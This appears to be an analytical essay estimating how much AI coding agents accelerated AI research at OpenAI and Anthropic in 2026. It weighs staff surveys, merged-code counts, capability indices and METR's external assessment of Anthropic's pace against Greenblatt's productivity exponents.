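OpenAI's survey of its research staff comes closest to a direct comparison of labour and compute. OpenAI asked them how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. The sample was 101 people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

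The headcount answer gives a rough estimate of uplift. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the full team without them, each remaining person does the work of about 1.67 people (1/0.6). Someone who believed the uplift was 2.83 should be willing to give up about 65% of the team in exchange for agents. The survey therefore fits Rush's scenario better than Kwa's main estimate, although Kwa's figure is for a different company.

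With Greenblatt's exponents, the two answers imply different benefits from agents, because losing 40% of labour slows progress by about 25% but losing 30% of compute slows it by only 15%. For both answers to describe the same benefit, the exponents would have to be about 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for labour. This compute exponent is at the lower end of Ho and Whitfill's range, and with these values agents would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.23.

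This calculation relies heavily on answers to two hypothetical questions. People may have reasons unrelated to research for not wanting to trade away colleagues, which would make agents look less valuable. They have also reorganised their work around agents, so losing agents now might hurt more than never having had them. And a team can get through three months with less compute by postponing its largest experiments, but it would eventually have to run them. The survey is stronger evidence that both inputs matter than for any exact exponent.

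Changes in OpenAI's models are also inconclusive. TechRadar reports that the company's internal capability index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.17 times the 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's index. But the two indices use different benchmarks, and OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's index. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

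### Limits other than code and chips

Some problems need so little compute that chips are unlikely to be the main constraint. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026) tracks records of algorithmic efficiency for seven problems, including the chess engine Stockfish and two contests to train small models faster, nanoGPT and CIFAR-10. AI had contributed to records in both contests, but none of the seven problems showed a clear acceleration like those METR found in mathematics and software vulnerability discovery.

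If coding had been the main obstacle in these contests, much faster coding should have produced improvements more quickly. A shortage of good ideas may explain why it didn't. Another possible explanation is that each record is harder to beat than the last, so faster work may only have kept progress from slowing. METR's data also end too early to include much work by the newest models.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists in other fields and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly put back into research. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In a chemistry laboratory, the backlog may come from a shortage of equipment or of people to run it, so the survey isn't evidence about chips in particular. But it suggests that testing hypotheses hasn't become easier as quickly as producing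 them has.

Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how strongly compute limits machine learning research by randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. A company could also vary how much each team may use coding agents. If labour and compute can't easily replace each other, additional agents should help the teams with small compute budgets least. Because each team makes only two recipe changes a quarter, such a trial would need many teams or several years.

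A company can use its job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to experiments, to record how long finished experiment code waits for chips and how long chips sit idle. If the wait for chips grows after researchers start using a new coding tool, the tool is producing experiments faster than the chips can run them. Researchers sometimes submit weak experiments just to keep their place in the queue, so someone would also have to check whether the waiting jobs were worth running.

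## Anthropic's 2026 figures as a test of the analogy

If the five premises failed badly enough, a company could merge eight times as much code while its models improved no faster than before. Anthropic is the best public test case because it has published several figures drawn from software work, and METR has since examined how fast Anthropic's models improve. In its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR concluded that they are improving about twice as fast as they used to. That speedup is much smaller than the company's software figures or its staff's estimates would suggest if taken at face value.

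### Six figures and the premises behind them

Three figures in the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and a fourth comes from the company's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the staff estimates from October, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's estimate of the growth in capability scores. The last column lists the premises a reader relies on most when treating each figure as evidence about the pace of progress.

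| Figure | Date | What it counts | Source | Main premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | Second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Anthropic | All five |
| Over 80% | May 2026 | Share of merged lines written by Claude | Anthropic | Items are similar in value; failed work is waste; labour is the limit |
| About 4x | March 2026 | Median staff estimate of output with AI, compared with no AI | Anthropic | Choice of work is fixed; labour is the limit |
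| About 12x | October 2026 | Average staff estimate of productivity with AI, compared with no AI | The Indian Express | Choice of work is fixed; labour is the limit |
| 26% | August 2026 | Share of AI R&D work that Claude leads under human supervision | Anthropic's September post | Items are similar in value; choice of work is fixed |
| 1.9x | October 2025 to October 2026 | Growth rate of capability scores, compared with the rate before October 2025 | METR, quoted by Mowshowitz | Goals are specified in advance |

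Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The published counts also leave out much of the exploratory work because they cover only lines merged to production. Anthropic's leaders have estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Code for a failed experiment that never reached production adds nothing to the published counts, which is the third premise in practice.

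The share of code that Claude writes doesn't determine how much faster anyone works. If engineers had kept writing as much by hand as before, an 80% share would mean five times as much code in total. When the total is eight times what it was, the other 20% is 1.6 times an engineer's old output. Some of that 20% isn't handwritten, because it includes auto-generated files and code by Claude that Anthropic's system failed to recognise.

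The March poll asked 130 employees from the research teams about the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless of AI. The wording deliberately holds the choice of work fixed, so the answers should exclude tasks that people do only because AI makes them quick. The code counts include these tasks. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That estimate overstates the value of the work, as with other Cadillac tasks, though the work was probably still useful. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat below 4x.

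It is less clear what the October figure measures. The Indian Express reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says they worked up to 12 times as fast. The difference in wording matters because METR's survey of technical workers found a large gap between speed and value. The October estimate is double what staff reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

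The share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. This kind of share can rise without AI taking over any work that people used to do. If people lead 100 pieces of work and Claude leads 35 new ones, Claude's share is 26%. If Claude instead took over 26% of the old work completely, the same people could finish about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). Both cases assume that the pieces of work are comparable, but designing a new training method and running a routine sweep of settings differ greatly in value.

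These figures also support each other less than they seem to, because one new model can raise the volume of code, Claude's share of it, and the staff's opinion of their own productivity in the same month. Only the growth in capability scores measures the models that the research produces.

### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code and pull requests, and records of spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

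The main outcome measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was more cautious in its overall judgement, concluding that Anthropic was "likely" improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising. This wider range reflects METR's doubts about what the index means as well as the statistical error in the scores. The reporters Chan and Huamani mention disagreements within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

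METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It roughly guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and made few fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this would soon change.

METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae, they were informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and a gain for one person does not mean an equal gain for the company. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, but they would also be consistent with many other figures, because someone who heavily discounts a report of "12 times" can arrive at almost any smaller number.

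METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if progress doesn't stop, a shortage of chips can offset much of the gain from faster researchers.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions freely and state where they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make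 METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. This makes its judgement more credible than a company's own account, but the public still has to take most of the argument on trust. Anthropic allowed METR to publish only the index result, and METR's confidence may rest largely on other evidence.

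### Comparing staff estimates with the pace of progress

The following arithmetic is illustrative and uses Greenblatt's formula with compute unchanged. With a labour exponent of 0.55, the October self-reports would imply a pace of

12^0.55 ≈ 3.9

Working backwards, a pace of 1.9 implies an uplift of

1.9^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.2

The table repeats both calculations with the lower exponent of 1/3, based on Ho and Whitfill's estimate.

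| Starting figure | Result with an exponent of 0.55 | Result with an exponent of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift of 4 | Pace of 2.1 | Pace of 1.6 |
| Uplift of 12 | Pace of 3.9 | Pace of 2.3 |
| Pace of 1.5 | Uplift of 2.1 | Uplift of 3.4 |
| Pace of 1.9 | Uplift of 3.2 | Uplift of 6.9 |
| Pace of 2.8 | Uplift of 6.5 | Uplift of 22 |

With the lower exponent, an uplift of 12 is consistent with METR's results, since it implies a pace of 2.3, which is well inside the confidence interval. An uplift of 12 is hard to reconcile with those results only if the higher exponent is used, because even the top of the interval then implies an uplift of just 6.5. In that case, the results would suggest that Anthropic's staff overestimate their productivity by a factor of almost four.

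Assuming that labour and compute are poor substitutes gives an even closer match. In the CES formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, an uplift of 12 gives a pace of 1.85. The staff could then be right about their own work, and the fifth premise would account for the whole gap. This explanation can be tested, because at an elasticity of 0.5 the pace can never exceed twice its old level without more compute, and Anthropic would already be close to that ceiling. If AI raises the pace to three times its old level next year with no additional compute, either the 2026 staff estimates were too high or the elasticity is above 0.5.

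Timing explains another part of the gap. The October polls cover work with the newest internal model, but the index covers a whole year, and staff had weaker models for much of it. The self-reports of 4x in March and about 6x with Mythos 5 correspond to paces of 2.1 and 2.7 at the higher exponent. An average over the year would therefore be well below 3.9. Research done in October also takes time to affect a finished model.

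Diminishing returns also complicate the comparison. If good ideas are harder to find than in 2024, researchers need some uplift just to keep up the old pace, so a pace of 1.9 takes more uplift than the table suggests. The index therefore can't show whether the staff polls are accurate, but it does show that 12x shouldn't be read as the rate at which Anthropic's models are improving.

### Well-specified tasks in a capability index

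The capability index avoids the problems of counting code, but it relies on a version of the first premise. Someone must fix a benchmark's criterion in advance so that a program or a language model can grade the answers. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend from such well-specified tasks to "messy" ones.

A company that uses AI for research has a specific reason to worry about this. Agents were very good at raising a fixed score in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but poor at open questions in the one by Kirgis and colleagues. If Anthropic's agents speed up research with a clear score more than other research, its models will improve fastest on the abilities that benchmarks cover. The index would then rise faster than the models' usefulness in messy work. METR also considered the opposite error, because growth in the index has sometimes understated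 growth in the models' real-world effects.

Revenue covers messy work too, since customers pay for whatever they find useful. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total speeds up simply because Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. This makes the rising growth rate weaker evidence of an acceleration than it looks.

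Suppose one company starts with a revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company has for serving customers. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how fast research is going, though it is useful for checking whether benchmark gains reach anyone.

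### Delays and baselines

A company can count merged code every week, but it finishes few frontier models in a year. If each model's score typically lies 1.5 points above or below the trend, and the trend rises by 14 points a year, then two models released three months apart give an estimate of yearly growth with a standard error of about 8.5 points. Doubling the pace would add 14 points a year, which would be hard to tell from chance. With five models spread evenly over a year, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and a doubling would be obvious. An index like this can therefore measure the pace over a year but not over a quarter.

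Outsiders get data on new models later than the company does. METR's estimate includes three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October. The system card for Haiku 5.5, which covered fewer of the new models, had put the acceleration at 1.7x. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the trend jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise did not change.

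In spring 2026, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the index scores of eight of its frontier models and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line, which is about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1.0 point above it. An analyst could have called Mythos Preview the start of an acceleration or a lucky outlier, depending on which of the two models seemed more representative.

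The acceleration also depends on the growth rate in the earlier period. If growth went from 13.6 points a year to 25.8, the acceleration is 1.9x. If Anthropic was unusually slow in the earlier period and a more typical rate would have been 17 points, the acceleration is only 1.5x. METR lists unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it might be overstating the acceleration.

A change in training methods can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of them. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

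Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, in the middle of METR's baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025. Suppose the scores of Anthropic's models rose by 10 points a year before that release and by 20 points a year afterward. The baseline average would be about 14 points a year, so growth after October 2025 would appear 1.4 times as fast, even though the growth rate had not changed since February. A one-off jump in scores in February would raise the baseline average and reduce this apparent speedup. Reasoning models are therefore unlikely to explain all of the 1.9x, but they could explain some of it without any contribution from AI coding.

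### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, not that AI does 80% of the research. A rate 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. On this estimate, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.18 times the old rate without AI. AI would therefore contribute a factor of about 1.6 (1.9/1.18), or 1.7 if the 80% is measured on a logarithmic scale.

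The evidence for the 80% is mostly redacted, and the public part is an argument by elimination. METR ruled out faster scaling of training compute. The remaining possible causes are AI, more staff, more experiment compute, better training data and new methods that people found on their own. Experiment compute could still have grown, because a company can give its researchers many more chips for small tests without training its final models on more. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling experiment compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6, the same factor that METR guesses for AI. METR had data on several of these inputs, so it may have good reasons to consider them less important, but readers can't reconstruct its argument.

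Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is a reason not to credit AI with every improvement that happens while people use it. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic attributed the model's jump in capability to human efforts without sharing details. METR likewise concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. AI's share seems to have grown since then, so a single percentage for the whole year would hide most of what happened.

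Merged code alone can't show whether additional code improves models, because better models also write more code. Suppose researchers discover a better training method without any help from AI. The method produces a better model, which writes more code, so the company's capability scores and merged code rise together. A chart of the two would look the same if the additional code had improved the models. Separating these cases would require knowing whether the rise in code came first and whether the additional code was part of the work that made the next model better.

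Anthropic could learn more by giving some research teams a new internal model a few months before others and comparing what each team contributes to the next training recipe. Each team makes few contributions, but Anthropic is large enough that it could pool the results over several model releases. It could also trace the largest gains in one new model back to the experiments behind them and ask the researchers which of those experiments they could have run without AI. The data METR had, which attributed progress to specific staff, would be a good starting point.

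### Anthropic's risk reports of February and August

Anthropic's regular reports on the risks of its models show how much a risk assessment depends on the choice of evidence. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR reviewed this section and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

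Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6. It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

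By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic lowered its confidence in this judgement because models were scoring too close to the maximum on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed Anthropic's report as unusually informative, provided that the company was not leaving out the worst of it.

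METR later compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The gap may be smaller than the headline figures suggest, because Anthropic's threshold of twice as fast compared research with AI to research without it, whereas METR's doubling compares 2026 with earlier years. On METR's 80% guess, AI itself contributed a factor of 1.6 or 1.7 in October, still below two.

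This distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, refers to "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already. On 5 November McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position under the policy. That report would be most useful if it compared the pace with and without AI separately from the pace now and in earlier years, since a company can cross a threshold on one measure but not the other.

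### The case that sceptics underestimated the acceleration

There is a good argument that caution about software figures misled people. Merged code and staff estimates were rising steeply months before METR's assessment, and people who took them as a sign of faster research turned out to be right. Many careful observers did not expect research to speed up so much. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

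The sceptics' concern is clearer from an earlier exchange about an Anthropic system card, which had reported a median self-reported uplift of 2x among heavy users of its model and a mean above 3x. In *wunan's shortform*, a forum thread about these numbers, one commenter rejected them because METR's developer trial had shown that people overestimate how much AI helps them. That trial was a good reason to doubt the size of the reported uplift, but not to assume that the true uplift was close to zero, especially since the trial had tested much older tools.

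Kwa's July calculation is the best evidence in favour of the software figures, because it started from a count of merged code and came close to later estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. He discounted the eightfold increase in merged code to an uplift of about 2.5, which Greenblatt's exponent converts to progress 1.66 times as fast. Four months later, METR's estimates implied a factor of 1.6 or 1.7.

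The match is less impressive because the discounts could have been set very differently. Under Rush's assumptions, the same eightfold increase gives a pace of only 1.17 to 1.30. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3x, so its assessment doesn't clearly favour Kwa over Rush. Kwa's estimate is also for the second quarter, while METR's is for October, when staff were using stronger models.

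Measuring progress by merged code would also have missed an earlier acceleration. Anthropic's output of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, yet by the end of that period reasoning models, which came from a new way of training, had begun to speed up progress across the industry. A rise in merged code may be a decent sign that AI is helping researchers, but the pace of progress can change for reasons unrelated to how much code people write.

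The sceptics were therefore too cautious about the direction but mostly right about the size. Greenblatt's 1.3x was much closer to METR's 1.9x than an eightfold or twelvefold pace inferred from Anthropic's figures would have been. Even so, underestimating the pace may be more dangerous than overestimating it for a regulator deciding how soon to act.

One more year of data may not settle how closely code tracks progress. Combining Kwa's simplest model with Greenblatt's formula raises the growth in code to the power of 0.275 (0.5 × 0.55), so another doubling of Anthropic's code should speed up progress by only about 21%. METR's confidence interval for the past year, 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to detect such a change.
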